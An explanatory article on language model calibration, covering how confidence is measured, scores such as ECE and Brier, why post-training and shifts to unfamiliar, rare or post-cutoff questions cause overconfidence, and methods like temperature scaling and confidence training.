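# Language model calibration on unfamiliar, rare and post-cutoff questions, and on answers that users dispute

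## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated, and on which questions?

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developer trains it on a large body of text and then tunes it to answer questions. Its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so anyone deciding which answers to check needs some measure of the model's confidence.

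A language model is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, and on 60% of those to which it gives 60%. A calibrated model need not be accurate. A model that is right a third of the time is still calibrated if it gives its answers about 33% confidence, and its users can then see that the answers are unreliable.

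Whether a model is calibrated depends on the set of questions. Most published results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. People also ask about tasks that no benchmark covers, obscure facts, and events that happened after the training text was written.

### Reading confidence from a model

Confidence here means the probability that a model assigns to its answer being right. Researchers measure it by token probability, agreement between samples, or stated confidence, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the literature into the same three categories.

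Token probability is one measure of a model's confidence. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. If a question offers options A to D, the probability of the letter B is the model's confidence in option B. For longer answers, researchers combine the probabilities of all the tokens, often with a geometric mean so that length alone does not lower the score of longer answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used a variant called P(True). They showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "True" as the measure of confidence.

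Open-ended answers are a problem for this method, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability between them. Measuring agreement between samples avoids this. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

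Stated confidence is the simplest to get, because it only requires asking the model for a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure". This works even when a developer does not release token probabilities.

Token probability, agreement across repeated answers and stated confidence need not match. Token probability mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording. Agreement measures consistency, and a model can produce the same mistake 50 times out of 50. Stated confidence is generated text, so post-training shapes it as it does any other text. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared stated and token confidence on the same answers and found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher on average. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the model's internal activity just after the answer explains up to 38% of the variation in stated confidence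 beyond what the answer's token probabilities explain.

Even one method of measuring confidence can give very different results when the prompt changes. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, from a bare question to a prompt asking for a guess and its probability. Average token confidence rose from 0.15 to 0.73. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed whether token confidence or stated confidence looked better calibrated. A calibration figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

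### The definition and the three scores

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the formal definition that most later work uses. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level c between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

A model is calibrated if, among all the questions it answers with confidence c, the fraction it answers correctly is c. No finite test can check this at every value of c, so researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of answers that are correct.

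| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | wrong (0) | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.7 | right (1) | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.7 | right (1) | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.7 | wrong (0) | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.7 | wrong (0) | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.3 | right (1) | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.3 | wrong (0) | 0.09 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. For N answers, of which n_m fall in bin m,

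$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

At 0.9, the model is right on three of four answers, a gap of 0.15. At 0.7, it is right on two of four, a gap of 0.20. At 0.3, it is right on one of two, a gap of 0.20. So ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.18.

ECE ignores the direction of the error. For that there is overconfidence, which Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, took over from psychology:

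$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

Average confidence in the table is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.60, so the model is overconfident by 0.10 overall. This gap is smaller than the ECE because the model's underconfidence at 0.3 partly cancels its overconfidence at higher confidence levels.

The Brier score dispenses with bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c_i in each answer and the outcome o_i, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

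$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - o_i)^2$$

The last column adds up to 2.58, so the score is 0.258. Lower is better, and a model that gave 50% every time would score 0.25, slightly better than this one.

Real measurements need at least hundreds of answers, and the result still depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width in their main comparison, Kadavath and colleagues used 10 bins with equal numbers of answers, and Michael and colleagues added a separate bin for answers at exactly 100% confidence. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore deserve little weight.

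### Calibration without discrimination

A model that gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has zero ECE and zero overconfidence, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30% of answers that are wrong. The model lacks discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The 70% model scores 0.5, the same as chance. The ten answers above make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Counting ties as half, the right answer has higher confidence in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 15/24, or 0.625.

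Conversely, a model can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives 99% confidence to each of seven right answers and 95% to each of three wrong ones, its AUROC is a perfect 1.0 but its ECE is about 0.28. This failure is easier to repair than confidence that never varies, because someone with enough marked answers can learn to treat 95% as a warning sign. When every answer has the same confidence, relabelling that confidence can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

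Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the same point against relying on ECE alone, and noted that the Brier score combines both properties:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}$$

Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers. Resolution lowers the score when a model separates groups of answers with different accuracy, and reliability raises it when the model is miscalibrated. For the table, the score is 0.240 − 0.015 + 0.033 = 0.258. The model separates its answers slightly, but miscalibration adds more to the score than this separation subtracts.

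### From image classifiers to chat models

Researchers in 2005 had found small neural networks well calibrated, but Guo and colleagues found that the larger, more accurate image and document classifiers of 2017 mostly were not. A 110-layer network sorting photographs into 100 categories had an ECE of 16.5%, against under 5% for an old five-layer design. Guo and colleagues explained that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. They reduced the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.3% with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. They chose that number using held-out images of the same kind as the test images.

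Language models at first looked better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on several sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, which has exam-style questions in 57 subjects. When the models answered by choosing a lettered option, the largest ones were well calibrated, even on questions that invite popular misconceptions, and calibration generally improved with size. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

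OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on part of MMLU. The two matched closely after pre-training, the initial stage in which the model learns to predict text. The match was much worse after post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier seen something similar in their own assistant models and had largely corrected it, on three evaluations, with one temperature adjustment.

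Nakkiran and colleagues have since offered an explanation. Pre-training penalises a model more when it gave less probability to the text that came next. If a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right only 60% of the time, lowering its probability on those answers would reduce the penalty. Training should make this easy improvement, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to reach. Post-training by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, does not necessarily correct such overconfidence.

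More than 650 experiments largely supported the theory. Nearly all the pre-trained models were calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The pre-trained version of Mistral-7B and a version tuned to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version further tuned with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. That last version was markedly miscalibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) draws the same contrast between pre-trained and post-trained models.

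The size of the loss varies a good deal. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on MMLU before and after post-training. Average ECE was about 6 points before post-training and 22 after it, in the chat format that ordinary users see. Post-training itself accounted for 13 points of the increase and the chat format for under 3. The increase ranged from 5 points for the larger Llama model to 36 for the smaller Gemma model.

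Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the evidence on how this affects calibration is mixed. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that slow, exploratory reasoning made stated confidence better calibrated, even in models not specially trained for it. But *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 6 to 21 points overconfident as its reasoning allowance grew from zero to 384 tokens. The two results do not directly conflict, because the second test asked models to reproduce the confidence levels that climate experts attach to statements, which is different from answering factual questions correctly. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the GPT-5 family had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, so the improvement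 came between low and standard effort. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always do better than older ones.

Some recent frontier models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was 82% accurate, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the study's clean questions, where nothing buried the relevant evidence.

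### A model and a set of questions

Every number so far describes a model on a particular set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues remark that the definition of calibration "depends crucially on the distribution", meaning the population of questions used for the average. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence on every question in a test, and is right on 95% of the easy half and 65% of the hard half. It is calibrated on the whole test but overconfident by 15 points on the hard half.

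Michael and colleagues found that 11 models averaged 88% stated confidence and 79% accuracy over all their question sets. The models were overconfident on law-school logic problems and on spotting false answers, but mostly underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension. People show the same "hard-easy effect", probably because confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), GPT-5.4's confidence before attempting logical reasoning problems had an ECE of 0.48, and the models' calibration errors were lower on trivia. Question format also affects calibration. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) cut GPT-4o's ECE from 0.45 to 0.04 by adding answer options to the same questions.

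Three kinds of question lie furthest from the usual benchmarks.

An unfamiliar task is unlike those that developers used to train the model or adjust its confidence. One example, from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* by Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), is "Prove or disprove this open conjecture in geometric analysis." The researchers had a model estimate its chance of success on 100 such problems.

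A rare-fact question is about something that seldom appears in training text. Chhikara gives the example "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The correct answer is Michio Sugeno, but a model answered Geoffrey Hinton with 93% confidence.

A post-cutoff question has an answer that depends on events after the training cutoff, the date beyond which the training text contains little or nothing. For GPT-4 as first released, the cutoff was September 2021. An example for that model in early 2023 is "Which country holds the men's football World Cup?" France held the title at the cutoff, but Argentina had won it since. "France" would therefore be a stale answer, meaning one that was once correct but is wrong when the question is asked.

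The categories can overlap, as with an obscure award from last month.

### Why disputes raise the issue

A disputed answer is one that the user contests in the next message, by calling it wrong or by offering another. Whether the model should stand firm or give way depends on how often its disputed answers are right, which benchmark accuracy does not show. If people object mainly when they have spotted a mistake, a model that is right on 90% of a benchmark could be right on only half of its disputed answers, and standing firm because it is "90% confident" would then be wrong half the time. Always giving way is no better, and OpenAI listed gullibility towards users' false statements among GPT-4's faults. The chat format also biases confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models gave an answer 16 to 27 points more confidence, on average, when it appeared as their own than when the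 identical answer came from the user. Researchers have barely begun to measure whether disputes fall mostly on unfamiliar tasks, rare facts and recent events.

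## Why can a calibrated model become overconfident when the questions change?

A calibration figure is an average over questions, so it can change when the mix of questions changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 200 of its answers on a test. It gets 90% of 150 familiar questions right and half of 50 unfamiliar ones. That makes 135 + 25 = 160 right answers, or 80%, so the model is perfectly calibrated on these questions. Users then ask it 50 familiar and 150 unfamiliar questions, and it again gives every answer 80% confidence. If its accuracy on each kind of question is the same as before, 45 + 75 = 120 of the 200 answers are right, or 60%, and the model is overconfident by 20 points.

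| Share of unfamiliar questions | Accuracy at 80% confidence | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | underconfident by 10 points |
| 25% (the test) | 80% | calibrated |
| 50% | 70% | overconfident by 10 points |
| 75% (in use) | 60% | overconfident by 20 points |
| 100% | 50% | overconfident by 30 points |

The model was miscalibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar questions from the start, but the two errors cancelled in a mix of three familiar questions to one unfamiliar. Adjusting a model's confidence to fit a test set can produce this kind of cancellation, because it fits the confidence to the average of that set.

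### The general condition

Take all the answers that a model gives with confidence c, and sort them into groups. If group g makes up a share w_g of these answers and has accuracy a_g, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = \sum_g w_g\, a_g$$

A new mix of questions can change each group's share of the answers given at a confidence level. Because the shares always add up to one, overall accuracy at that level stays the same if all the groups whose shares change are equally accurate there. If their accuracies differ, calibration can hold for a particular new mix by coincidence, but not for new mixes in general. For example, overall accuracy doesn't change if a group with 90% accuracy and a group with 70% accuracy each gain the same share from a group with 80% accuracy.

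Unfamiliar questions can therefore be harder without damaging calibration, as long as the model's confidence reflects the difference in accuracy. If the model in the example gave 90% confidence to its answers to familiar questions and 50% to its answers to unfamiliar ones, it would be calibrated on every mix of the two.

One remedy is multicalibration, which requires calibration within each group of questions as well as overall. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, form the groups by clustering similar prompts and by asking the model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Their basic algorithm finds the group and confidence level with the largest error, shifts those confidences by the average error, and repeats until every group is within a set tolerance. The groups may overlap, so a question can count as both mathematics and high-school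 level. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of grouping by topic, so that scores are right on average for medical questions as well as across all questions. The method needs marked answers from each group, so it can't correct confidence on kinds of questions that nobody collected. Detommaso and colleagues also warn that it can overfit when a group has few marked answers.

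Accuracy can stay the same while calibration gets worse. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives an example in which half the answers have 75% confidence and half have 25%. On the first set of questions, each group's accuracy matches its confidence, so overall accuracy is 50%. On the second set, the answers with 75% confidence are right 25% of the time, and those with 25% confidence are right 75% of the time. Overall accuracy is still 50%, but the calibration error has risen from zero to 50 percentage points.

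### New questions and new answers

In the familiar/unfamiliar example, only the questions change, which statisticians call covariate shift. If X is the question and Y its right answer, *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in P(X), how often each question comes up, with no change in P(Y|X), the answer that goes with each question. In concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes. For example, "Who is the mayor of this city?" has one right answer before an election and may have another after it. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) describes a pure form of concept shift, in which people keep asking the same questions.

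Covariate shift can upset calibration even when no question has changed its answer, because confidence reduces everything about a question to one number. Very different kinds of questions get the same 80% confidence, and the model's accuracy at that confidence level depends on which of them people ask.

Under covariate shift, a model's confidence can at least change with the question, because the model processes an unfamiliar text differently from a familiar one. Token probability may spread over several candidate answers, and repeated samples may disagree. But confidence may also stay high, as in Chhikara's example of the obscure award, where the model gave a famous name with 93% confidence.

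Concept shift offers no such signal. Given the same prompt, a model with the same weights computes the same probabilities before and after an office changes hands. Suppose it names the holders of 100 offices with 95% confidence and 95 of the names are right. If 19 of those 95 offices then change hands, 76 names are still right and the model is overconfident by 19 percentage points. A prompt may state today's date, and a model may have learned that mayors change more often than capital cities. These indirect clues could justify lower confidence across all 100 answers, but they don't show which 19 are out of date.

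Afrin and Shihab prove a more general version of this limit. Suppose an engineer has answers to old questions, marked right or wrong, and the model's answers and confidence on new questions, without marks. The new answers could be 25% right or 75% right, and the engineer would see the same data either way. Any method must therefore produce the same corrected confidence in both cases, and in at least one of them it will be wrong by 25 points or more. Doing better requires marked answers to the new questions or an assumption about how the right answers behave. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) similarly calls concept shift the hardest type of shift because the change happens outside the learning procedure.

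The boundary between the two shifts is not always clear. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones. For example, if a test had no open research problems, there is no earlier relation between such problems and their answers to compare the new one with. Questions about recent events can also involve both shifts, since some are old questions with new answers and others are about things nobody could have asked about before.

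### Why one temperature is not enough

The most common way to adjust confidence after training is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues used on their image classifiers. The raw score that a model computes for each possible answer is called a logit, z, and a single positive number T divides all of them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If four options have logits 3, 1, 0 and 0, the first gets a probability of 81% without scaling (T = 1) and 55% with T = 2. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Dividing the logits by a positive temperature keeps the options in the same order, so the model's answer and its accuracy stay the same.

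To choose T, an engineer runs the model on held-out questions with known answers, records the logits, and searches for the T that minimizes the average penalty. The penalty for each question is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for the right answer. The engineer then uses that T for all later questions. The same method works for a stated confidence p, except that the engineer divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by T and converts the result back to a probability.

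Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out questions and the later ones come from the same distribution, and under that assumption correcting with a single number worked very well. When they fitted a separate multiplier for each category of image, the multipliers came out nearly equal, so the error was apparently much the same everywhere and a single number could remove it. A still more flexible correction overfitted and left their 110-layer network with an ECE of about 25%, worse than with no correction.

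In the familiar/unfamiliar example, no single temperature can correct both groups, because it changes every 80% confidence to the same new value. Raising 80% to 90%, the accuracy of the familiar answers, takes a temperature of about 0.63, while lowering it to 50%, the accuracy of the unfamiliar ones, would take an infinite temperature. Once the mix has reversed, an engineer with new marked answers could choose T = 3.4, which lowers 80% to 60% and restores calibration on the new mix. The model would still be underconfident on familiar answers and overconfident on unfamiliar ones, and if the old mix returned, it would be underconfident by 20 points overall.

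Afrin and Shihab tested how well such corrections transfer by fitting them in one domain and applying them in another. They asked language models to state the probability that another model's answer was correct, in eight domains that included mathematics, computer code and summarisation. For eight small open models, the average Brier score before correction was 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would give.

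| Correction | Average improvement in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature from another domain | 0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling from another domain | 0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature from 16 marked answers in the new domain | 0.171 | 9% |

Platt scaling fits a second number, which shifts all the log-odds up or down, and in this test the extra flexibility did more harm than good. A correction fitted on sixteen marked answers from the target domain worked better than one fitted on another domain. But the best result still leaves a Brier score of about 0.24, hardly better than answering 50% every time, so most of the gain probably came from making extreme confidence scores less extreme. Stronger models can gain less from recalibration and lose more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with a Brier score of 0.232, and Platt scaling fitted on another domain made it worse by 0.052 on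 average. With only 24 test questions per domain, the result of any single transfer between domains is noisy, and only the averages are very informative.

Under covariate shift, an engineer can in principle recalibrate a model without new marked answers by giving more weight to old questions of the kinds that have become more common. In the example, counting each familiar answer one third as much and each unfamiliar answer three times as much gives a weighted accuracy of 60%, the true figure for the new mix. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) uses such weights to recalibrate a classifier for new data. Afrin and Shihab prove that exact weights give the right result if the right answers have not changed and the old set contains every kind of question in the new one. In their own transfers, the weighting made no difference because no old questions resembled the new ones,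 and a simple classifier could tell the two domains' questions apart almost perfectly. Where weighting does work, it corrects only the average, as a new temperature does.

A more flexible correction may work better when the questions change. In one test of Mistral-7B on out-of-distribution questions, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.31 with a single learned temperature and 0.08 with a separate adjustment for each token in the vocabulary.

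### Are the new questions simply harder?

Unfamiliar questions also tend to be difficult, and both people and language models are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones (the hard-easy effect), even when nothing about the questions is new. Difficulty, rather than novelty, might therefore explain all of a model's overconfidence on unfamiliar questions.

The usual explanation is regression to the mean, which involves no bias towards confidence. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) traces both to random error in people's judgements. Someone with only a rough sense of how hard a test is will, on average, estimate a score closer to their usual one than the score they get. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* explains that very bad performance leaves more room to overestimate than to underestimate, and that the reverse is true of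 very good performance.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out exactly when the effect appears. Let d be the share of right answers on a test and f the average confidence. Across a series of tests, overconfidence rises as accuracy falls whenever

$$\text{sd}(f)\cdot\text{corr}(d, f) < \text{sd}(d)$$

where sd is the standard deviation across tests and corr the correlation. Nearly everyone meets this condition. A person whose confidence has nothing to do with the questions meets it, because the correlation is zero. So does a person who is perfectly calibrated question by question. Give that person many tests of 20 questions, each with a 75% chance of success, and luck alone will produce some scores of 65% and some of 85%. Average confidence is 75% throughout, so the person looks overconfident on the first tests and underconfident on the second.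 Merkle concludes that the effect can't distinguish good judges from bad ones.

Harvey (1997) objected that those who explain overconfidence as a regression effect seem to mean something different by the word from what psychologists had set out to explain. For language models, the part of Merkle's argument that rests on luck matters less, because the tests are longer. Chance moves a score by about 10 points on 20 questions but by only about 1 point on 1,500, the number that Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, put to each model on each of four benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated an average confidence of 98% to 100% on all four while its accuracy ranged from 60% to 92%. Its overconfidence varied from 8 to 40 points simply because its confidence barely moved. (The paper's most extreme case, Kimi K2, is less trustworthy. Its 6.6% accuracy on a four-option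 test is far below what guessing would give, which suggests a fault in the scoring.)

Michael and colleagues designed a test, LifeEval, that varies difficulty and almost nothing else. They preregistered the study by publishing their analysis plan in advance, and they tested the same 11 models that averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. LifeEval gives the model an American's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that its guess is within a certain number of years of the truth. A wider range makes the question easier. The researchers scored each guess with the true probability from official US life tables instead of a single right-or-wrong outcome, so the kind of luck that Merkle describes does not affect the scores.

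On the hardest items, which had the narrowest range, the models averaged 34.2% confidence when the actual probability was 9.6%. With a range of 20 years either way, they averaged 80.5% confidence when the actual probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points while the actual probability rose by 82. Every question follows the same template, so novelty cannot explain why the models were overconfident with the narrowest range and underconfident with the wider one.

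The size of the effect varied among the 11 models tested, all of which date from 2025 or earlier. Average ECE on LifeEval was 0.037 for the five reasoning models and 0.150 for the six chat models. The reasoning models' stated confidence also correlated much more strongly with the actual probability (0.94 against 0.48). Recalling the life tables may explain part of that advantage, since another model, acting as a judge, found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had drawn on them in about 71% of their responses. The hard-easy effect remained in the responses without such signs.

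Difficulty also depends on the model. On the study's law-school logic problems, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with 86% confidence, making it overconfident by 50 points. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was right 97% of the time on the same problems with 82% confidence, so it was underconfident by 15 points.

Other studies also find that models' confidence changes too little with difficulty. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), all 12 models were more overconfident on hard tasks than on standard ones, and their average overconfidence grew from about 20 points to 42. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that the confidence of three older models varied with difficulty even less than people's does. When the researchers asked for confidence first and for the answer in a separate prompt, the models' confidence varied more with difficulty and they were less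 overconfident.

### Separating novelty from difficulty

Difficult questions can produce overconfidence even when they aren't novel, and research on people suggests how to find out whether novelty adds to it. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reviewed 130 sets of results in which people chose between two answers to general-knowledge questions, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. In 35 of them, the researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. In the other 95, they had selected the questions in some other way. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 72% on the random questions and 64% on the selected ones.

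Their explanation closely resembles the familiar/unfamiliar example. People rely on cues that usually work, and their confidence matches their accuracy on the ordinary mix of questions. Test writers like surprising facts, so they include too many questions on which those cues mislead. Critics replied that the selected questions were merely harder. Juslin and colleagues compared hard selected and random sets with the same accuracy, 65%. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones, so difficulty did not explain all of the overconfidence on selected questions. The comparison is limited because it used only 12 random sets and 29 selected ones, from studies that also differed in other ways.

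A similar study of language models would compare familiar and new questions on which the same model is equally accurate. If the model is right on 60% of both and averages 65% confidence on the familiar questions and 80% on the new ones, novelty adds 15 points of overconfidence. If it averages 80% on both, difficulty is enough to explain the overconfidence. The researchers should match the two sets using a separate batch of answers, because sets matched on the answers under study could have equal accuracy partly by chance. They would also have to keep the prompt, the number of answer options and the method of measuring confidence the same, because each of these affects calibration by itself. Both sets would have to be selected in the same way, too. A set built from questions that earlier models got wrong contains many misleading questions, which can make a model look overconfident even on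 familiar subjects.

Easy new questions would be a particularly useful test, because if only difficulty matters, models should be as underconfident on them as on easy familiar ones.

Researchers need a different comparison for stale answers, because the question has not become harder in any way the model could detect. They can check whether the model is less confident about facts that have changed since its training cutoff than about similar facts that have not.

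The result would affect how developers correct the overconfidence. If difficulty explains all of it, a correction fitted on hard familiar questions should also work on new questions of equal difficulty, so developers could prepare it in advance. If novelty has a separate effect, they will need graded answers to the new questions to fit the correction.

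## How much does calibration degrade on unfamiliar tasks, and can training prevent it?

Calibration gets worse when a model is asked more of the questions on which it is overconfident, but how much worse has to be measured. Ovadia and colleagues at Google and DeepMind made the first large measurement in 2019, using image, text and advertising classifiers. They compared seven ways of getting confidence from a neural network, first on ordinary test data and then on data they altered step by step.

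### Blurred photographs and unknown bacteria

The tests on photographs used 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each. The corruption changed the images but not the correct answers, which is called covariate shift. Some networks sorted small images into 10 categories (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and others sorted larger photographs into 1,000 (ImageNet).

Networks with temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one number, had low ECE on undamaged and lightly damaged images, but their ECE rose sharply as the damage increased. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over the damaged versions of each test set.

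| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped, but ensembles stayed best calibrated on heavily damaged images. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks that started training from different random values. Their predictions tend to match on a clear picture and differ on a badly blurred one, so the average confidence falls without a separate step to detect the blur. Dropout has a similar effect and takes fewer resources, because it switches off random parts of a single network and averages many passes. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did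 not help, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but running them takes five times as much computation as running one.

Temperature scaling did worse in the advertising test. The networks predicted whether people would click on an advertisement, and the researchers replaced a growing share of the categorical data with random values. Temperature scaling had been fitted to the original data, and it raised median ECE on the altered data to 0.113, from 0.097 without correction. Ensembles did not reduce median ECE either (0.100).

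Some test inputs came from classes the models had not been trained on, so none of the available answers was right. Networks trained to recognise 10 classes of bacteria from their DNA were tested on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were right. A text classifier trained on 10 newsgroup topics was given posts on 10 others, and temperature scaling hardly increased its uncertainty.

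Later models lost less calibration on unfamiliar data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers, especially those without the sliding filters of older designs, were better calibrated, and that their calibration degraded less when the data shifted. Neither model size nor the amount of pre-training fully explained the difference. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) tested two early pre-trained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On out-of-distribution examples, their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of older models without pre-training.

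These models, however, were classifiers that chose from a short list of labels. Switching a chat model from algebra to medicine changes its task much more than blurring a photograph changes an image classifier's.

### Does a learned sense of "I know this" transfer?

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". Models trained on trivia questions could still partly predict their success on other tasks, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated there.

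In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss with a similar technique. They trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B using only mathematics problems. A probe is a small network that reads a language model's internal activity and predicts whether the model's answer will be right.

| Test questions | Model's accuracy | Probe's ECE | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 0.12 | 0.84 |
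| Computer code | 77% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Factual questions | 31% | 0.21 | 0.64 |

The error on code must be mostly underconfidence, because only 23% of the answers were wrong and overconfidence could therefore account for at most 0.23 of the ECE of 0.71. A miscalibrated predictor can thus be either underconfident or overconfident on a new task. The probe's discrimination also fell most of the way to chance (an AUROC of 0.5). A separate language model that Li and colleagues trained to judge the questions did no better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on mathematics and 0.55 on code.

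Their explanation is that such predictors learn from a fixed record of right and wrong answers, and so pick up superficial cues, such as how hard a problem looks. Those cues may not predict correctness in the same way in another field.

CoCA trains a language model to state its confidence before it answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and the target confidence is the share of attempts it gets right, so 6 correct attempts out of 16 give a target of 37.5%. This target changes as the model changes during training. The reward for the stated confidence falls with the squared distance from the target, and the model earns a separate reward for answering correctly.

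After this training on mathematics, the 7B model's stated confidence improved on all three kinds of question. ECE fell from 0.52 to 0.10 on mathematics, from 0.22 to 0.16 on code and from 0.58 to 0.26 on factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.71 on mathematics, from 0.57 to 0.72 on code and from 0.63 to 0.69 on factual questions. The gain in discrimination transferred well to code and factual questions, but the gain in calibration transferred only partly.

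CoCA applies the confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence, and the accuracy reward only to the answer. When Li and colleagues applied one combined reward to the whole response instead, AUROC dropped from 0.74 to 0.52 on code but hardly changed on mathematics (0.74 against 0.73), so testing only on mathematics would have missed the benefit of separate rewards.

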